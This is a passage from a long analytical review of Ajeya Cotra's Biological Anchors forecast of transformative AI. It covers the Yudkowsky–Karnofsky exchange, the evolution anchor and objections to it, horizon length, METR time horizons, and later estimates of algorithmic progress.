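- Brute force would not work at about that cost. The estimate is then no bound, but there is also no reason to call it predictably too high.

Yudkowsky had wanted to say both that the estimate was too high and that it did not give an upper bound. His character admits that "there's some justice to that" and now holds that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model of the world makes Cotra's dates look too late to him.

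The revised position is consistent. B could be infinite because brute force never works, while C is small because somebody finds a quite different method in 2030. Cotra's figure would then be too high without being a bound on anything. But this position means Yudkowsky can no longer derive an earlier date from a flaw in Cotra's method. He has to derive it from his own model, which the dialogue doesn't describe in any detail. His character says he hasn't tried to settle on a median year. Karnofsky similarly complains that Yudkowsky seems to expect an entirely different path sooner than Cotra does but doesn't argue for it.

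For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale running from the computation needed to repeat evolution, 10^43 operations, down to the computation needed to run a single brain. In 1960, a researcher with unlimited computing power might have had no quicker way to AGI than a huge evolutionary tournament between programs. Gradient descent moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, and further discoveries should move it further. He doesn't recommend using the scale to predict a year, and calls it a clever argument that gives people a slightly better answer while they keep making mostly the same errors. The scale also assumes that 10^43 operations of blind search would have worked, though he had just declined to grant Cotra the same assumption about gradient descent.

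### Whether brute force would work at all

In terms of probability, the bound says that for any amount of compute x,

P(C ≤ x) ≥ P(B ≤ x)

Cotra estimated the right-hand side of the inequality. If compute is the only obstacle, the true probability of arrival by a given year is at least her estimate. Using Lin's 50% probability that no anchor is enough lowers the minimum for 2100 from 78% to about 43%. The inequality still holds, but a minimum of 43% doesn't make arrival by 2100 likely, so 2100 is no longer even a soft upper bound.

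In *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin questions whether the architectures of the early 2020s will scale, and also whether researchers could use their compute to find a better one. They would first have to specify a set of architectures to search. Variations on existing networks may not include one that works, while the set of all possible programs certainly does (assuming a computer can be intelligent at all), but no feasible search would find it. Lin argues that nobody knows how to specify a set that contains a solution and is also small enough, or orderly enough, to search efficiently. Without such a set, even a very large amount of compute would not guarantee success.

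Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would be enough either, but he thinks something not too far from it would be a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of work on designs and training environments. Yudkowsky called the premise tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true". Karnofsky's numbers are still not very far from Lin's. He could sympathise with anything from one in three to 90% for 2100, a range that includes the 43% that follows from Lin's figure.

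Later evidence favours Karnofsky on the architectures. The scaling laws have mostly held since 2020, and according to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 most people who still forecast dates beyond the 2040s expected the current approach to prove fruitless. Lin's 50% therefore seems too high as a judgement about current designs. Their success so far doesn't refute her argument about the search, but that argument matters only if they stop improving.

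Brute force could also fail for lack of suitable training data. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply, greghb, pointed out that GPT-3's developers were lucky, because an enormous supply of text already existed for training a model to predict the next word. Nobody knows whether text contains everything a transformative model must learn, or what data would be needed if it doesn't. Another commenter answered that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much to have 2,000 professionals build training environments for five years, at $100,000 a year each. greghb thought this worked for tasks like translation, where people know what good data looks like, but doubted that it would work for the tasks that matter most.

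Karnofsky called this "one of the most compelling objections" to Bio Anchors and thought it stronger than the points Yudkowsky focused on. But he expects companies to work on whatever is still missing once compute is plentiful. He also suspects that rich training environments may need only simple ingredients, because much of the challenge in the human environment came from competing with other humans, and AIs could compete with each other. The objection weakens his later dates less than his earlier ones. A ten-year delay in finding the right data would leave a bound of 2100 largely unchanged, but it would invalidate a forecast that compute will be sufficient by 2036 and transformative AI will follow immediately.

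### The evolution anchor

Someone who doubts that neural networks will scale can still use the evolution anchor. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a search that uses as much computation should have a fair chance of producing it again. Karnofsky relies on this argument for the 2100 row of his table because Cotra projects that by then somebody could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed.

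Cotra's figure for that total treats the roughly 600 million years of animal life as if nematodes had done all the computing:

10^16 s × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Humans add little to the total, because there have been billions of them for only a tiny part of that time. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the past million years, they would have added about 2×10^38 FLOP, or 0.2%.

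An upper bound can include computation that made no difference to human evolution, because the excess only makes the bound more generous. The total's dependence on worms, which critics find absurd, is therefore harmless here. The bound may be too low, however, if Cotra left out something that evolution needed.

The estimate leaves little room for omissions. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose, reports that Cotra let better algorithms cut this anchor's 2020 requirement by a factor of 100,000 at most. That lowers it from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36. Her ceilings on spending and chip prices allow about 2×10^36 FLOP in 2100, so the median evolution estimate only just becomes affordable this century. In her model, the chance that the anchor's requirement is affordable reaches 50% around 2090 and stays there. Raising the estimate tenfold would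 make the median unaffordable before 2100.

### Objections to the 10^41 figure

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections to this anchor and recorded how far each would move it. They also made their own estimate based on energy.

| Change to the estimate | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fairly simple simulated environment | up, by a negligible amount | 10^41 FLOP |
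| Simulate the Earth molecule by molecule | up | 10^60 FLOP |
| Use the physical limit on computation for the whole Earth | up | 10^45 FLOP |
| Allow for luck in how evolution went | up, by as much as six orders of magnitude | 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP |
| Allow for not knowing what to search through | up | no estimate |
| Allow for evolution's inefficiency | down | no estimate |
| Convert energy at the efficiency of a brain or body | slightly down | 6×10^40 or 2×10^40 FLOP |

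The widest disagreement is about the environment. Cotra counted the computation inside nervous systems, but an animal's nerves respond to food, predators and weather, so repeating evolution would require simulating those as well. The blogger meanderingmoose argues that nerve cells have no special place in the calculation. When a child learns, the brain's own computation makes the brain more capable. Evolution improves the genome through the survival of whole animals in their environment, so the heart and the surrounding landscape count as much as the neurons. If each atom involved performs one calculation per second, the post's assumptions multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt use, although the post itself gives 10^70.

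Nuño Sempere also raised the issue of the computation needed to simulate the environment. His estimate is at the other extreme in Ahuja and Schmidt's table. It adds between 5×10^27 and at least 4×10^29 FLOP, less than a billionth of the original estimate. The two results are 19 orders of magnitude apart because nobody knows how detailed a world must be before intelligence can evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to work on this question but found it hard to make progress.

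If a project used as much computation for the environment as for the nervous systems, the anchor would double to 2×10^41 FLOP. The extra 10^25 FLOP/s, spread over the Earth's 5×10^14 square metres, would provide about 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough for a detailed video game covering the whole planet. Divided among the worms instead, it would provide only 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm's entire surroundings. The environment would therefore need a modest amount of computation if large animals in a simplified landscape are enough, but could need an enormous amount if the chemistry around every worm matters. Molecular detail seems excessive, since most of what molecules do in a rock or an ocean doesn't affect which animals survive. But Cotra's margin is so thin that even an environment requiring ten times as much computation as the brains would break the bound for this century.

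Ege Erdil estimated the total from physics in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Together with the rate at which the Earth can radiate energy away, it caps how much computation of any kind could have happened on the planet. After various reductions, this gives the 10^45 in the table. Ahuja and Schmidt thought it unrealistic to assume that living things compute at the physical limit, so they used the efficiency of the human brain and of the human body instead, and got figures slightly below Cotra's.

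Their agreement with Cotra supports her estimate of the computation done by brains, but not her treatment of the environment. Sunlight reaching the Earth over 10^16 seconds carries about 2×10^33 joules. A brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, so at that rate all the sunlight could power nearly 10^47 FLOP. The estimate of 6×10^40 FLOP therefore counts only about a millionth of the energy. That is reasonable for estimating the computation done by animals' nervous systems, but it assumes that everything outside the animals can be ignored, which is the point in dispute.

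Erdil's main point is that evolution may have produced general intelligence here by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, so its evolution here doesn't show that 600 million years of animals is usually enough. If only one planet in a million with that much animal evolution ever produced general intelligence, its inhabitants would see the same history that humans see, but repeating the process would take about a million runs on average. That would account for the full six orders of magnitude and raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP. Even after the maximum reduction from better algorithms, it would be 10^42 FLOP, about 500,000 times what Cotra's ceilings allow in 2100.

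Nobody knows how large this correction should be, because Earth is the only planet known to have animals. A commenter on Erdil's post added that anyone who adjusts for being an observer should also consider that most observers with human-like histories might live in simulations, which would favour histories that lead to advanced technology. Researchers also don't need all the luck evolution had, since they can study the brains it produced. But that argument relies on progress in neuroscience instead of brute force.

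Evolution's inefficiency, by contrast, suggests that the estimate is too high. Selection rewarded intelligence only where it helped animals reproduce, whereas researchers could reward it directly and wouldn't need a population of 10^21 worms. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3% for this reason. Inefficiency is a good objection to using 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate, but it doesn't weaken the upper bound, since it implies that less compute would be enough. It may even offset the other objections to the bound. If directed selection reduced the compute needed by six orders of magnitude, it would cancel the largest correction for luck.

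Karnofsky therefore thinks it is reasonable to reject the older figure of 10^43 as a median, but not to call it irrelevant, because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He suspects that whoever produced the figure in 2006 may have meant it as an upper bound. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky would probably accept a bound based on simulating evolution in enough detail, but would find it too large and too uncertain to help predict dates.

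The exact position of the bound has a limited effect on near-term forecasts. Suppose somebody knew only that the requirement was between GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP and 10^41 FLOP, and spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. They would give each tenfold increase in compute about a 5.7% chance of being the one that was enough. Raising the bound to 10^60 would lower that to about 2.7%.

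## Horizon length and the cost of training

The three neural-network anchors, to which Cotra assigns 65% of her total weight, differ only in horizon length. Their median estimates range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, so this one input shifts the estimate by seven orders of magnitude.

More exactly, horizon length is the average amount of experience needed to tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change improved the model. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, so the units in her formula cancel:

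training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per sample) × (number of samples)

Each sample, or data point, lasts for one horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, contrasts balancing a pole on one's hand, where a mistake shows in under a second, with running a company, where feedback takes months or years. With Cotra's central figures, training with a one-second horizon requires 6.5×10^30 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the same number of samples with a one-month horizon (2.6 million seconds) requires 1.7×10^37 FLOP, which is more than six orders of magnitude higher.

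At growth of 3.6 times a year, the longer horizon would delay the forecast by about eleven and a half years. In his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander played down the choice of horizon because the forecast has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude anyway. But the shortest and longest horizons differ by six orders of magnitude, half of that distance, and even neighbouring anchors differ by three.

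### The exchange between Cannell and Kokotajlo

Cannell and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued about horizon length in 2022, in the comments under a post by Cannell. Cannell said the concept "seems ill formed". He said that Cotra had invented the term, and that if it described something real, researchers would already be seeing its effect when they measured scaling laws. He also thought it would have failed to predict what had already happened, since by his account Cotra's formula implied that the AI of 2022 should be nowhere near human vision, or even primate vision.

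Kokotajlo also had doubts about the concept, but he gave no weight to its absence from the literature and asked for an argument about the concept itself. He took the point about vision more seriously, since it was hard to deny that computers could see well. He asked Cannell to work out and publish the numbers, and said that if Cannell was right, this would be fairly strong evidence for shorter timelines.

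The complaint about scaling laws has not held up. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of horizon length directly. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Hilton and his colleagues had networks label handwritten digits for an immediate reward, but set the algorithm to credit each reward to earlier guesses as well. They varied the number of guesses sharing the credit, h, from 1 to 256. The number of guesses a network needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line, except at the shortest horizons and for the larger networks:

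samples = a + b × h

The constant a is roughly the amount of data the task needs when feedback is immediate. The second term, b × h, is the extra data needed because the model can't tell which guess earned the reward. Rewards for unrelated guesses add noise to every correction. The variance of that noise grows in proportion to h, and averaging it away takes proportionally more samples. Once b × h is much larger than a, doubling the horizon doubles the data needed, as Cotra had assumed. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which is about training AI agents, still builds on this result.

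The digits task is artificial, however. Each digit is independent of the one before, so the network never has to plan or explore. Hilton and colleagues also left open whether *a* is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

Neither man worked out the numbers on vision in the exchange, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the visual system is a tenth of the brain. Cotra's figures would then be 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^13 parameters, for which her scaling rule gives about 10^14 samples. With a horizon of only a tenth of a second, training would take 10^28 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM, one of the largest training runs of its time, had used about 2.5×10^24, according to Epoch AI. If computer vision was close to human by 2022, the formula overestimated the training compute by a factor of several thousand.

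Cannell was right that the formula does badly on vision. But horizon length can't explain the error, because recognising an image has one of the shortest horizons of any task. The error has to come from the assumed model size or number of samples, unless computer vision was further from human level than both men thought.

Cannell also considered a charitable reading, on which horizon length could stand for sparse rewards. He pointed out that brains and advanced networks get around sparse rewards by learning to predict their own input, which gives them constant feedback. This objection holds, and it makes horizon length hard to apply in practice. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use it to estimate the compute for transformative AI. For example, someone learning to run a company probably learns a lot from feedback that arrives well within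 months, and nobody knows how to divide the task into its shorter parts or how much each part matters.

### Why Cotra came to favour shorter horizons

Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons was meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning new things. To find out which of two models learns a skill faster, one has to let both of them learn it, so a single sample lasts as long as the learning does. She illustrated this with a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game in an hour. For a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters, the sum is

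3,600 s × 10^11 FLOP/s × 6.5×10^10 samples ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

or about $200 million in 2020. She thought this price could explain why nobody had done it.

In 2020 Cotra already saw ways to shorten the horizon, such as having a model imitate experts or having human raters reward steps that usually lead to good results. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played matches of about 20 minutes, but it reached a high standard with a horizon of around two minutes, mostly because it was so good at fast combat. Cotra also modelled training that mixes timescales, from one second up to 32 years. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, but nobody had measured q.

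By 2022 she thought short horizons much more plausible, although she had seen little evidence that meta-learning now needed less compute. Her view had changed because she expected less of the first transformative system. She had pictured a model that could automate science in general, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting speed-up would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Programmers have left an enormous amount of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code itself, so a model could become good at this work without learning new skills as efficiently as a person does. She added an explicit anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second instead of the 32-second median of her short band.

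One commenter objected that AI research is often limited by compute for experiments rather than by the number of researchers, so automating the researchers might speed it up less than she expected. That would weaken the argument for short horizons, which depends on AI that automates research being enough to bring about the other kinds.

### More samples per parameter

A separate 2022 finding raised the number of samples in the formula. Researchers at DeepMind, using a language model called Chinchilla, found that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, P, to get the best result from a given amount of compute, whereas Cotra had assumed it grows as P^0.8. The best ratio was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, compared with about two samples per parameter in her central case. A model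 of 3×10^14 parameters would therefore need 6×10^15 samples instead of 6.5×10^14, which raises the compute requirement about ninefold at every horizon length.

Cotra treated the Chinchilla result as a reason for somewhat longer timelines. A commenter found that odd, since learning how to train models more efficiently should bring transformative AI closer. Cotra's conclusion follows if the model has to be the size of a brain, because the result then raises the compute needed to train it. The commenter's follows if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, because a smaller model trained on more data gets there with less compute. The second premise is more reasonable, because developers choose the size of their models and don't face the brain's constraints. A person can't live ten times as long to take in ten times as much data, so evolution may have had to make the brain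 larger than would otherwise be efficient.

### Training on long tasks in practice

Developers now train language models in stages with very different horizons. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text and gets feedback on every token, several times per subjective second. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on longer tasks whose results a program can check, for example by running tests on the code the model has written.

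Cotra's formula can handle this mixture if one averages the horizon over all the samples. If one sample in 3,600 lasts an hour and the rest last a second, the hour-long samples use half the compute. The short-horizon anchor therefore gives a good estimate of total training compute only if a model can learn long tasks from thousands of times fewer samples than it needs for pretraining.

The compute needed to train a model on long tasks can grow much faster with task length than in Cotra's formula. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and receives a reward only if every step is right. It earns a reward on 35% of ten-step tasks but only 0.5% of fifty-step tasks, so it learns nothing from nearly all the longer attempts. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of this situation, the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with the number of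 steps. A curriculum that starts with short tasks and gradually lengthens them avoids this, because the model earns rewards often enough to learn at every stage.

*KLong* (2026) describes an agent whose developers followed this approach, first training it to imitate pieces of long solutions, then using reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that training became more stable when agents could bundle several steps into one action or split a goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training.

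That kind of transfer has limits. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small language model of 1.7 billion parameters on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. The model then succeeded on 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. The longer tasks also gave it more to keep track of, so length may not be the only cause of the drop, and larger models may transfer better. Still, Cotra was right to model transfer between timescales as partial, though the size of q remains unknown.

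### What METR's time horizons can show

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure with a confusingly similar name, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

| | Horizon length | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A training problem | A trained AI |
| What it measures | Experience needed to tell whether a change helped | Length of the tasks the AI can complete |
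| Whose time it counts | The model's subjective seconds | A human worker's hours |
| A higher figure means | Training costs more | The AI is more capable |

Alexander used METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that AIs could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Since they were not yet AGI, he considered the "seconds" anchor ruled out. He also doubted the "years" anchor, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do.

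The first inference rests on confusing the two measures. Under the short-horizon anchor, a brain-sized model trained on feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes would be transformative, and the median estimate of the compute needed to train it is 10^31 FLOP. Refuting that would require training such a model and finding that it wasn't transformative. Nobody had come close by 2026. Even if effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, the fast rate Alexander reports, it would have reached only about 5×10^29 FLOP.

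METR's results may favour the short-horizon anchor, because language models do much of their learning from feedback on single tokens yet can complete tasks that take a person hours. Training with a longer horizon doesn't guarantee a long METR time horizon. For example, a program that learns from the results of ten-minute StarCraft matches can still be unable to do office tasks that take a person just as long.

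METR's results would be better evidence if they showed how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal without a very large jump in METR's time horizon. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Long-task training may have contributed to that acceleration, but pretraining and other methods were changing too.

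The measurements are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lowered the recent 50% estimates but generally kept them within the confidence intervals.

Alexander's argument about the "years" anchor has a different weakness. It relies on how long projects last, but Cotra based her case for long horizons on how long it takes to see whether one model learns better than another. An employee who leaves after a year has still spent decades learning, with a brain that evolution shaped over many generations. In 2022, Cotra herself gave a better reason to doubt the long-horizon anchor, which is that the first transformative systems may not need to learn as efficiently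 as people do.

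## Algorithmic progress and changes of method

Cotra's model accounts for algorithmic progress by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. She had studied algorithmic progress less than any of the model's other main inputs. In a passage that Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, she admitted to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and said she had relied mainly on a single study.

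### Six image classifiers

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. The result chosen was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP that later networks needed to match that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less. Across six networks that were each the most efficient of their time, including AlexNet, the trend is a halving of the compute needed every 16 months.

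The 44-fold gain is slightly uncertain because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Cotra also had a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, in which halvings took between 13 and 36 months. She chose a slower rate than ImageNet's for two reasons. Researchers can't work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, as large groups could on improving ImageNet scores, because nobody has trained such a model. It might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about how far to adjust.

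The same study contained reasons to adjust the other way. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In the board game Go, one research group made an eightfold gain in about a year. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method underestimated progress, because it starts counting only once somebody has reached a level of performance and so misses the work that made that level reachable. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, until it matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They concluded that efficiency might often improve faster before a capability exists than afterwards.

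Cotra's first reason for a slower rate and this reason for a faster one both start from the fact that nobody had yet built the system in question. She had no measurement to show which reason mattered more.

### Yudkowsky's two tests

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character says that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that a steady reduction in the compute required is the wrong way to account for them. He expects AGI to come from "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than from training Cotra's 300-trillion-parameter network with somewhat less compute. He argues that researchers look for whatever is cheapest and quickest, and that three decades leave time for several large changes. As an example, he mentions mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into parts and use only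 a few for each input, though he didn't expect much to come of them.

He then proposes two retrodictions, which test a model by asking whether it would have got the past right. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, he says, it should be possible to:

- match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using only techniques from before 2017 and about twice GPT-2's compute
- play Go at a professional level using only the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

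The numbers follow from the assumed rate. If the requirement halves every h years, then methods that are n years old need 2^(n/h) times as much compute. GPT-2 appeared two years after 2017, which is about one halving. AlphaGo reached professional level nine or ten years after 2006, which is three or four halvings at 2.5 to 3 years each, and so a factor of 8 to 16. From 2006 to 2021 is 15 years, which gives

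2^(15/3) = 32 to 2^(15/2) ≈ 180

By Yudkowsky's own figure, the compute needed fell "around 50 times" from 2006 to 2021, halving roughly every 2.7 years. That would mean somebody with 50 times the compute could have reproduced any 2021 result with the methods of 2006, when researchers were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep. He plainly thinks this is absurd. His Open Philanthropy character insists the model retrodicts the past very well, but Yudkowsky leaves the character's argument blank because he can't guess what it would be.

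Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* doesn't address the two tests, but he doubts that a new paradigm is likely to dominate by 2040. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he suspects that earlier researchers changed approach more often because less was working. One commenter on the reply thought Yudkowsky's strongest point was that Cotra relied too much on scaling up existing models and should have modelled improvements in scaling itself. Besides saving a fixed share of the compute, a new method may also get more out of every further increase.

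### Later measurements

Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are faster than Cotra's. Erdil and Besiroglu (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022) went back to image classification with a statistical model and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under four months to over 25 months.

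Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose makers or others had tested them on predicting the words of Wikipedia articles and a standard set of news texts. To these they fitted a scaling law of the form

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

in which N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate with the calendar year. That growth is the algorithmic progress. Their preferred version gives a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Over the whole period it comes to roughly a 22,000-fold gain.

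This calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, so its fit can't show that progress was constant. The method also treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Anson Ho, its first author, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Parker Whitfill's critique of this assumption was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If Whitfill is right, growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess for 2026 was still a tenfold gain per year, because he wanted to include what companies do to a model after its initial training. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

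Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published recipes and public text collections of different years from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP each. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they gave a 1.57-fold improvement a year, about half of Ho's central estimate. Patel and Han list reasons why their estimate is low, including that many improvements pay off only at larger scale and that much model research went into making huge training runs possible, which small runs cannot show.

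| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 1.3 to 1.4 | 24 to 36 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 months |
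| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, all training | 10 | under 4 months |

Even the slowest measurement here is faster than Cotra's assumption. Alexander blames this input for most of the error in her date.

However, some of the measured gains may not help with the problem Cotra was modelling. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's FLOP gives a gain of more than thirtyfold. But developers had to train the large model first, so distillation can't lower the compute needed for the first transformative model.

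### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of where the gains came from. They started with a small modern language model and replaced its improvements one at a time with older methods, such as earlier ways of encoding word order. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including a new architecture, came to a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test still left the total under 100, far short of 22,000.

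They looked for the rest in the effect of scale. Before 2017, the usual language model was an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced that year, can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and compared how their errors fell as compute rose. Above a floor that no model can beat, they found

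LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)
Transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage widens. At a modest standard of prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a stricter standard it needed 29 times as much, and at the compute budgets typical of 2017 the factor was about 77.

Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, all the changes considered add up to a gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla finding about how to divide compute between model size and data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The gain from the Chinchilla finding is greater for larger models.

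This extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs used no more than about 10^17 FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Other researchers have also found innovations that matter more in large models. One is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes it as having little benefit in the small models of 2019 and a large benefit in later models.

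### What this does to the tests

The result of Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test supports his argument. Cotra's rate of progress implies that training GPT-2 without anything invented from 2017 on would take twice as much compute, but the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77. The true factor is probably higher, because GPT-2 was much larger than a typical 2017 model. Cotra's main source already contained some evidence of this, since the 61-fold gain it reported in translation came from replacing an older kind of network with a Transformer.

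This test is harsh because its two-year window contains the largest single improvement of the decade, so even an accurate average rate could fail it. But Cotra's average was also too low. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, the gain over eleven years is between 13-fold and 45-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3,360-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Yudkowsky's figure of 50-fold for the longer period since 2006, which he offered as a consequence of Cotra's model, is too low for the same reason.

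Nobody seems to have run the Go test. The nearest thing to evidence is Hernandez and Brown's guess of a factor of 1,000 or more for DQN, which was seven years newer than the methods Yudkowsky allows. There may be no such factor, because if an old method levels off below the target, no amount of compute will get it there. Cotra has a partial defence, because she treated breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible separately from steady progress, and deep learning between 2006 and 2016 looks like one of those breakthroughs. The defence doesn't help with GPT-2, since LSTMs already worked.

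These results are less kind to Yudkowsky's wider claim that nobody can graph the growth of knowledge. Researchers have graphed it, if badly, and they could express even the switch to Transformers as a multiple of compute. What they can't do is give one multiple that holds everywhere. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts. Measured against LSTMs, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year. Measured against ordinary Transformers, it is twice as efficient at the start and twice as efficient at the end, so its rate of progress is zero. (The twofold gain is also roughly what Yudkowsky's unpromising example turned out to be worth in training.)

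The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year without new ideas, because compute grows about fourfold every year and the Transformer makes better use of it. Bio Anchors treats algorithmic progress and compute growth as separate trends, but if they are linked, progress should slow when compute growth does. In Cotra's projections, compute grows by only about 36% a year once spending hits its ceiling. By the same relationship, the Transformer's advantage would then grow by roughly 11% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to use them, and calls the usual single multiplier "misspecified".

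So a corrected model would have faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's while budgets were rising steeply, and possibly slower progress later. How much slower depends on whether anyone finds another change as large as the Transformer, and two large changes in eleven years are too few to forecast the next one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress.

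### Why the task matters

Alexander explains Cotra's error by saying that matching AlexNet's performance was an easy task. Researchers have already made the simple improvements on easy tasks, but many remain at the frontier of AI. He writes that the apparent speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

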